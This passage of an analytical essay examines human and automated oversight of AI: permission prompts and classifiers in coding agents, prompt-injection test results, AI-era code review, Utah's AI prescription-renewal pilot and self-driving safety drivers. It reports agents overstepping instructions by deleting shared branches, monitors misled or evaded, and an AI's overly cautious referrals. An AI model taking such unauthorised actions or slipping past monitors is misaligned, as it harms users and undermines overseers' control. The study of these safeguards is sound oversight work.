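The Commission could also focus on the companies' wider duties. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach looks more promising than treating each test as a regulated activity,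 since both companies already sell advanced models and owe these duties anyway. The Commission would still have to show that the duties extend to work that Article 2(8) appears to exempt.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 governs such testing of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, when it takes place outside the supervised test schemes that national authorities run. The developer needs an approved plan, qualified people to oversee the test and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. People must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 60 from 2 August 2026, after the OpenAI and Anthropic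 incidents.

Even if Article 60 had taken effect earlier, it would be a poor fit for those incidents. It covers particular high-risk uses, and a hacking test of a general-purpose model isn't one of them. The Act also defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, but both companies intended their tests to stay inside such a setting. A company that plans a trial of hiring software on real applicants therefore has to meet conditions that may not apply to a company whose hacking test accidentally reaches real victims.

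Article 60's requirement that results be reversible is also useful to developers it doesn't cover, particularly when they first connect an agent to production systems. An agent can draft a refund for a clerk to approve, because the clerk can disregard the draft. It can edit a database if staff have practised restoring it and can recover orders placed since the last backup. It shouldn't start with permission to email customers, because an email can't be undone once a customer has read it.

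## Approval prompts in coding agents

Many programmers run a coding agent on the computer that holds their own files and passwords, where a mistake can do real damage. When Anthropic switched most of Claude Code's permission decisions to an automated check called auto mode, it published the measurements behind the change.

### One command through two gates

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and a project usually has some branches on the programmer's machine and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches, picks the ones that look old and writes a command to delete them from the server. Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server like this.

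In manual mode, the agent shows the command and asks for permission to run it. A programmer who notices that it affects the shared server can refuse, but one who presses "yes" without reading it may delete a colleague's work. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the possible answers in recent versions include approving the command and switching to auto mode, so a tired user can turn off the prompts while answering one.

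In auto mode, the command goes through up to three steps. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as code search, and any narrow types of command that the user has allowed in advance. The second allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic allows these edits because programmers can review them later using version control, which keeps a history of the code. Deleting branches from a server fits neither description, so the command goes on to the third step, the classifier.

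The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. In this example the user never mentioned the shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent then receives the reason and can either delete only the local branches or ask what the user meant. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

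Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from swaying it toward a bad decision. Anthropic's reasoning monitor had made that kind of mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's assumption that its whole environment was simulated. But the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may share other blind spots.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for one business plan, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later it was the default for individuals and teams working on their own machines. By November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

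### Signs that people had stopped reading

Anthropic's first argument for the change was that users approved nearly every permission prompt, 93% according to its March account and 97% according to its August one. Neither figure is strong evidence alone, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

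Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which shows that people read some of what the agent gives them. But a plan is a page of ordinary language about the user's own project, and people probably reject many plans because they prefer a different approach. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approved.

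Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so it added a check on commands that many users had already allowed to run without a prompt.

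*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 cases. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to stop asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user could approve it. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because they don't include harmful commands that users correctly refused.

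Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found that the 73% who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful about approvals than the rest. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey can't show that warnings are useless. It does show that being careful with code and being careful with commands are separate habits. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

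### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that used planted dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

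The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

If approval prompts catch 13.6% of harmful commands, removing the prompts without a replacement would increase the harm from those commands by only about 16%. Replacing the prompts with a classifier that catches 89% would cut the harm to about an eighth of what it is with the prompts. Auto mode encourages extra work, but a user would have to run nearly eight times as many commands before the classifier's misses caused as much harm as the testers' misses did.

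Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Some may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood what they were reading. Halving the number of prompts would probably not fix either problem.

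Keeping the prompts alongside the classifier would probably achieve very little. The testers had caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People might do much better if they saw one unusual prompt a day instead of one every few minutes, but the experiment didn't test this.

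### From paid testers to real projects

The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, while a developer whose customer database is at risk has a much better reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful and would bias the figure upward.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes make people attentive. It included 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, they reported approving without close review more often than the other developers did. These results are self-reported. Still, the assumption that developers of medical software read every prompt probably needs checking.

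The choice of dangerous commands may also have favoured the classifier. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The table shows how the classifier performed on these, on ordinary work by Anthropic's staff and on invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

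| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Invented data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a pull request without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history of the code. A dangerous command inserted into a session at random should be easier to catch because it doesn't stem from any such request.

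In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared system. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers say this figure isn't comparable with the 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested an early version. Even so, the result suggests that giving an agent vague instructions is risky on a system that other people use.

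The second stage of the classifier cuts false alarms to about a twentieth, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. That is sensible for a product that people will switch off if it keeps interrupting them. A team doing more delicate work might prefer to use the fast filter and send the 8.5% it flags to a person. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro had built a similar system that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over the messaging service Slack (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). He dropped it when auto mode came out.

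Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

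Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real projects, but its sample makes it hard to interpret. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If the same amount of work produced 100 flagged sessions in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions would be seriously harmful. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had told them to check commands by hand when working on important infrastructure. If they followed that advice, more of the dangerous work would have been in the manual group, which could make manual approval look worse even if it worked better.

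Anthropic paid for the experiment, graded the sessions and sells the product, so outside checks matter more. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

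The experiment provides strong evidence for replacing reviewers who aren't paying attention, but it doesn't justify replacing careful ones. If a reviewer stopped 95% of overeager actions, switching to a check that misses 17% would more than triple the number that get through. Anthropic accepted this in March, when it said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It kept its advice to check high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand when it made auto mode the default.

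Some of the customers in Vorwerck's account still review certain actions themselves. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads everything Claude writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineering manager at Garner Health set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so they may be more careful than most. Their exceptions still make sense, because they cover actions that affect other people or are hard to undo.

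### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem of users turning off all restrictions or allowing every command that begins with "python". The main difference from Claude Code is that Codex's automated reviewer sees only requests to go outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the feature changes only who reviews those requests, not the limits of the sandbox.

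The reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's request, the company's security policy and the action's likely effect. It only decides whether the action should run, while the main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a refusal as another obstacle. When the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions fell from 720 to three, which fits OpenAI's estimate of about 200 times fewer. These counts show how much less often users were interrupted, but not how many of the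 713 approved requests were dangerous.

OpenAI measured safety on invented cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users would approve, but it doesn't show that the approvals were correct, since a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. If users approved requests without reading them, some of the reviewer's approvals may have been mistakes.

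OpenAI's published results show that the reviewer catches most of the dangerous cases OpenAI invented. Unlike Anthropic's, they don't include a human comparison, so they don't show whether the reviewer catches more than the people it replaced. If OpenAI's users are anything like Anthropic's testers, the reviewer probably does catch more.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested both products in July. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each per model. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The auto mode result provides almost no evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With no checks at all, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce fewer than one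 success on average.

Without restrictions, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so running Codex with Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below OpenAI's own figure of 99.3%. The two sets of attacks were different, and some of Trajectory Labs' attacks may never have reached the reviewer. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser integration, so it didn't test either company's built-in browser protections. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measure of the underlying models, not of every safeguard a product might have. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after, which could also change the result. For Claude, there were no successful attacks in 720 attempts, but if the ten runs of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are only about 72 independent results. By the rule of three, the success rate could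 then be as high as about 4%.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox. An agent hiding its aims could also write a request that looked harmless. OpenAI relies on other monitoring for those risks.

### Code review after the work is done

When Claude Code edits a project file without asking, the safeguard is that a person can look at the change later. In most companies, a colleague does this in code review, reading and approving a pull request before it is merged into the shared code. Customers who leave agents running in auto mode still mostly depend on this review. Nuro's overnight agents and Adobe's page-building agents both hand finished pull requests to engineers. Because the engineers check the result instead of each action, they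 can catch faulty code before it is merged, but they see the work too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

The move relies much more on reviewers, who are also running short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met that goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

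Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and clicked "approve" on the rest, although some changes need no comment. The permission prompts had the same weakness, but nobody planted faults here to measure how many the reviewers missed.

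Late in the study, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes, which comes close to removing human code review for that part of the work.

Quality did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

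It is much weaker evidence that human review had become unnecessary. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or a confusing design can go unnoticed for years. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, as it did here, where reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times and all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew about 2.6 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they fixed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so an organisation with older software might not do as well.

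Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, though this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. The difference was largest among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", whose human review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so much of the gap comes from who they are and how they work, but the later fall is still large.

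At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI would soon produce more code than people could thoroughly check, and proposed automated code review as one of several monitors. The expected volume of code is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer catches what a person would have caught, particularly if it is similar to the model that wrote the code and makes the same mistakes.

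Automated tests can replace some of what a human reviewer does. Nuro gives its overnight agents tasks with a clear numerical score, such as reducing a program's memory use, so the agents can tell whether each change helped. But the score won't show that the new version is harder to maintain or leaks a password, unless someone has written tests for those problems too.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company could also measure its human and AI reviewers the way Anthropic measured permission prompts. It could plant known faults in a sample of pull requests, including some that the automated tests don't catch, and count how many each reviewer finds. It would need to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the code merged.

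## Doctors' review of AI prescription renewals

A contract between Utah and Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a chatbot, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, a decision the law normally leaves to licensed clinicians. It schedules the removal of the requirement that doctors approve renewals, reducing their review in three phases. The state and the company signed the contract in October 2025, although its title is *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The service opened in January 2026.

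### A renewal request, step by step

Suppose a patient has run out of refills for a blood pressure tablet. She opens a free account, an outside company confirms her identity, and she uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The software checks that the label has her name on it, then looks her up in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the software refers her to a doctor.

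If the records match, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. The contract requires a referral when a case is complex, the information conflicts or the medicine may be causing harm. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The AI can't change a dose or start a new drug, and its list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled substances.

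In the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. The drug list, the referral rules and the pharmacist will remain after doctors stop approving each renewal. A pharmacist may well notice that two drugs interact badly, but is less likely to notice that the chatbot didn't ask about a stomach ulcer.

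### The contract's three phases

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it is final. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the referred cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

The state has since changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's undated *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve each advance. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 240 of the 250 cases could have involved common drugs such as blood pressure tablets and only ten blood thinners, far too few to rule out frequent errors. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors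 will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances.

However, the new rule counts prescriptions, while the original contract counted patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published in August 2026, quotes Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle saying that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. So 250 prescriptions may be weaker evidence than 250 patients.

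The contract requires doctors to check every case in phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that they will check 10%, but the office doesn't list a reduction among its changes, so that figure probably belongs to phase three.

A review after the prescription goes out can still prevent some harm, because the damage from many medicines builds up over weeks and a doctor can phone the patient. But the review has to be quick, and the contract sets no deadline. Phase three protects individual patients much less. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are wrong. Doctors checking a 5% sample would review 50 renewals a month and find a wrong one about every four months, by which time about 20 wrong renewals would have gone out. Every prescription will still carry a doctor's name, but the doctor may have approved only the protocol that the AI follows.

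The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no required results. The phase-one benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, then patient satisfaction and speed. Only some of these benchmarks concern safety, and a company could improve its result on the first measure by approving more requests.

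Two other Utah pilots, Legion Health's and Nolla Health's, do have pass marks. In Legion's psychiatric pilot, the AI must stop and refer any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania, for example. Nolla's AI goes beyond renewals to diagnose and treat mild acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
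| Agreement needed to advance | None stated | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed mandatory referrals |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic's contract doesn't set a number, so neither Doctronic nor its critics can tell in advance what result would be good enough, though the office can still refuse its approval.

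### Results from the first five months

Utah published the first results in May 2026. They came from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and at least one doctor agreed with the AI in 97% of all recommended renewals.

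Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept 655 and question 65. The second doctor would agree with the AI on about 43 of those, leaving 22 that both doctors questioned. Of the 280 requests the AI referred, doctors would consider 193 appropriate and 87, or 31%, overly cautious.

These figures are evidence that the AI can tell easier cases from harder ones. If "overly cautious" means the doctor would have renewed the prescription, doctors would have accepted about 742 of the 1,000 requests. They would therefore have agreed with about 74% of renewals from a system that approved everything, compared with 91% of the renewals the AI chose.

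The second review could only raise the agreement figure, because second doctors saw only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned. Suppose second doctors had reviewed all 720 and questioned 9%, the same share as the first doctors. About 3% would be renewals that both doctors questioned, so the other 6% would be ones the first doctor had accepted. Both doctors would then have agreed with the AI on only about 85%. The agreement figure is therefore 97% if a renewal needs one approval out of two, 91% if it needs the first doctor's approval, and, under this assumption, about 85% if it needs both. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post, gave only the 97% figure and called the results "very reasonable".

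Doctronic would have missed Legion's first pass mark on any of these measures. This doesn't show that its AI is worse than Legion's, because Doctronic handles a much wider range of drugs and its doctors may ask for more information out of ordinary caution. If careful doctors question 9% of renewals for reasons that other doctors reject, even a perfect system can't reach 98% agreement with them. A company could reach that pass mark by improving the AI, narrowing the drug list, or choosing reviewers who ask fewer questions. The pass mark therefore needs a fixed definition of disagreement and a reviewer the company didn't choose.

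Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious referrals. Needless referrals can harm patients, since some will go without their medicine rather than attend an appointment. But unless the tuned system can perfectly separate the 87 needless referrals from the 193 appropriate ones, it will also approve some requests that needed a doctor. The earlier reviews would also be weaker evidence about the tuned system, because they assessed a different one. The state said it welcomed caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

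### Why agreement isn't correctness

The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI didn't ask an important question, or the patient gave a wrong answer, the doctor could make the same mistake, and the state would count the two as agreeing.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Surescripts dispensing records may not show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, an allergic reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. For example, a hospital might take a patient off a tablet without the patient understanding the change. The old prescription would still look active, the patient would say everything is fine, and both the AI and the doctor would approve the renewal. More reviews of the same file wouldn't catch the error, because the file doesn't show that the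 hospital stopped the drug.

The memorandum discussed requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing anything. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must encourage both but can proceed if the patient declines, as long as it records the reason. The office had a fair argument about access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and they may benefit most from the service. Pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions without a full record.

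The office's other reasons are weaker. It argued that a compulsory record would add little safety, partly because a doctor already reviews every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase two, and even in phase one the doctor lacks the missing record. The office also said that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes requiring current lab results for three blood thinners and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

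Those requirements would probably do more for safety than a higher agreement rate. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. These checks would collect the facts a reviewer needs, and they would continue after doctors stop approving each renewal.

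The AI isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a doctor, either. Before the pilot, Doctronic's scientists compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The leading diagnoses matched in 81% of cases. Where they differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of those cases. The study tested diagnosis rather than renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in an interview for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

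Comparing how often doctors disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other allows for honest differences of opinion. In slides prepared for its medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is less reassuring if the comparison covers only renewals that the AI recommended, because a program that approved every request in that group would do equally well. If two doctors each question 9% of those renewals, including 3% that both question, they differ from each other on 12%, while each differs from the AI on only 9%.

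Doctronic's own doctors are poor judges of when the company no longer needs their review. Doctronic pays them and wants to reach the next phase, so even honest doctors may give the AI the benefit of the doubt in close cases. They also review a recommendation the AI has already made, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised this problem in a letter to the board and said that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wanted evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

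The doctors questioned 9% of the renewals and criticised nearly a third of the referrals, so they were not approving everything. But the case for removing their review depends on what share of dangerous renewals they catch, which can't be calculated from agreement figures. Researchers could measure it by planting dangerous requests from invented patients, provided that someone cancelled the prescriptions before a pharmacy filled them. To check the AI itself, independent doctors could decide on a sample of real requests using full medical records and without seeing the AI's answers. Another panel could then rate how much harm each mistake might have done.

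About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These severity ratings are more useful than a percentage alone, but they cover only the cases in which a doctor noticed a problem. An outside team that tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the pilot's protections made harm to typical users unlikely.

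### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service, and that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. The complaint about not being consulted has some merit, because Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

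The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Officials promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two, and they invited the board to examine the results with them.

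The state's refusal to suspend the pilot was reasonable for phase one. If the doctors are attentive, a suspension would prevent little harm and stop the collection of evidence. But the state mainly argued that doctors made the pilot safe, which can't justify the later phase, when doctors stop approving renewals in advance. The board was worried about that phase, and the state's answer gave no clearer standard for reaching it than "consistent safety".

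Critics of the board also cite financial motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing bills, told Perrone that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping work that only they can do, and Doctronic has an interest in taking it over. These interests are a good reason to want judges with no stake in the result, but they don't resolve the objection about missing information.

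The dispute led the state to remove two drugs from the pilot: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is used in headache medicines. The state also set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

### The pilot in late 2026

Doctronic told Perrone in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August the pilot was still in phase one, and the state had started an independent review of the results. As of early December, neither the state nor the company appears to have announced the start of phase two or the review's findings.

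The contract's 12 months ended in late October. Doctronic could request an extension, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that renewal is its decision and not automatic. The office doesn't appear to have announced that decision either. Meanwhile, the wider programme has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

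If Doctronic moves to phase two, outsiders should be able to check the grounds for it. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the benchmark results that led to it. They should also publish how often the AI and doctors disagreed, compared with a measured rate of disagreement between doctors.

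## Safety drivers and the remote staff who replace them

A safety driver has a few seconds to act, often after hours in which nothing went wrong, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a prescription renewal can set it aside and phone the patient. Waymo and, more recently, Tesla have removed safety drivers from cars that carry paying passengers. Both companies still employ remote staff who do some of the driver's job, but not the part that needs a fast reaction.

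### Watching a car that rarely needs help

Uber's self-driving division tested cars in Arizona until 2018. Operators had to watch both the road and the software, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash. They kept their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take over in an emergency. They also recorded unusual events on a tablet.

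Operators have difficulty recognizing when the software is about to make a mistake. A pedestrian stepping into the road isn't in danger if the car is about to brake, but from the driver's seat the operator can't tell that it won't brake until it fails to slow down. An operator who steps in at once will sometimes override correct driving, as the safety driver near Munich seems to have done, while waiting to be sure uses up 66 feet of stopping distance every second at 45 mph.

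After a car has driven well for a long time, waiting to intervene seems more reasonable to its safety driver, and looking away seems harmless. Researchers call this automation complacency. The NTSB cites studies that found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People miss more failures when failures are rare, so an operator's attention tends to drop as the software gets better. Anthropic's testers also paid less attention to approval prompts as a session went on. They had a prompt to answer every few minutes, whereas a safety driver in a car that drives well may go days without needing to do anything.

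Operators can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the system makes fewer of them. Suppose a car's early software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and alert operators catch 95% of them, so five do harm. A year later the software makes only 20, but the operators have grown used to it and catch 75%. Five errors per million miles still do harm, even though the software makes 80% fewer errors.

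Removing the operators would have multiplied the harm by 20 in the first year, but would multiply it by only four in the second. A developer could reasonably treat this drop as an argument for removal, but it should first find out whether it can restore the operators' attention. If second-year operators were as alert as those in the first year, only one error per million miles would do harm.

### The crash in Tempe

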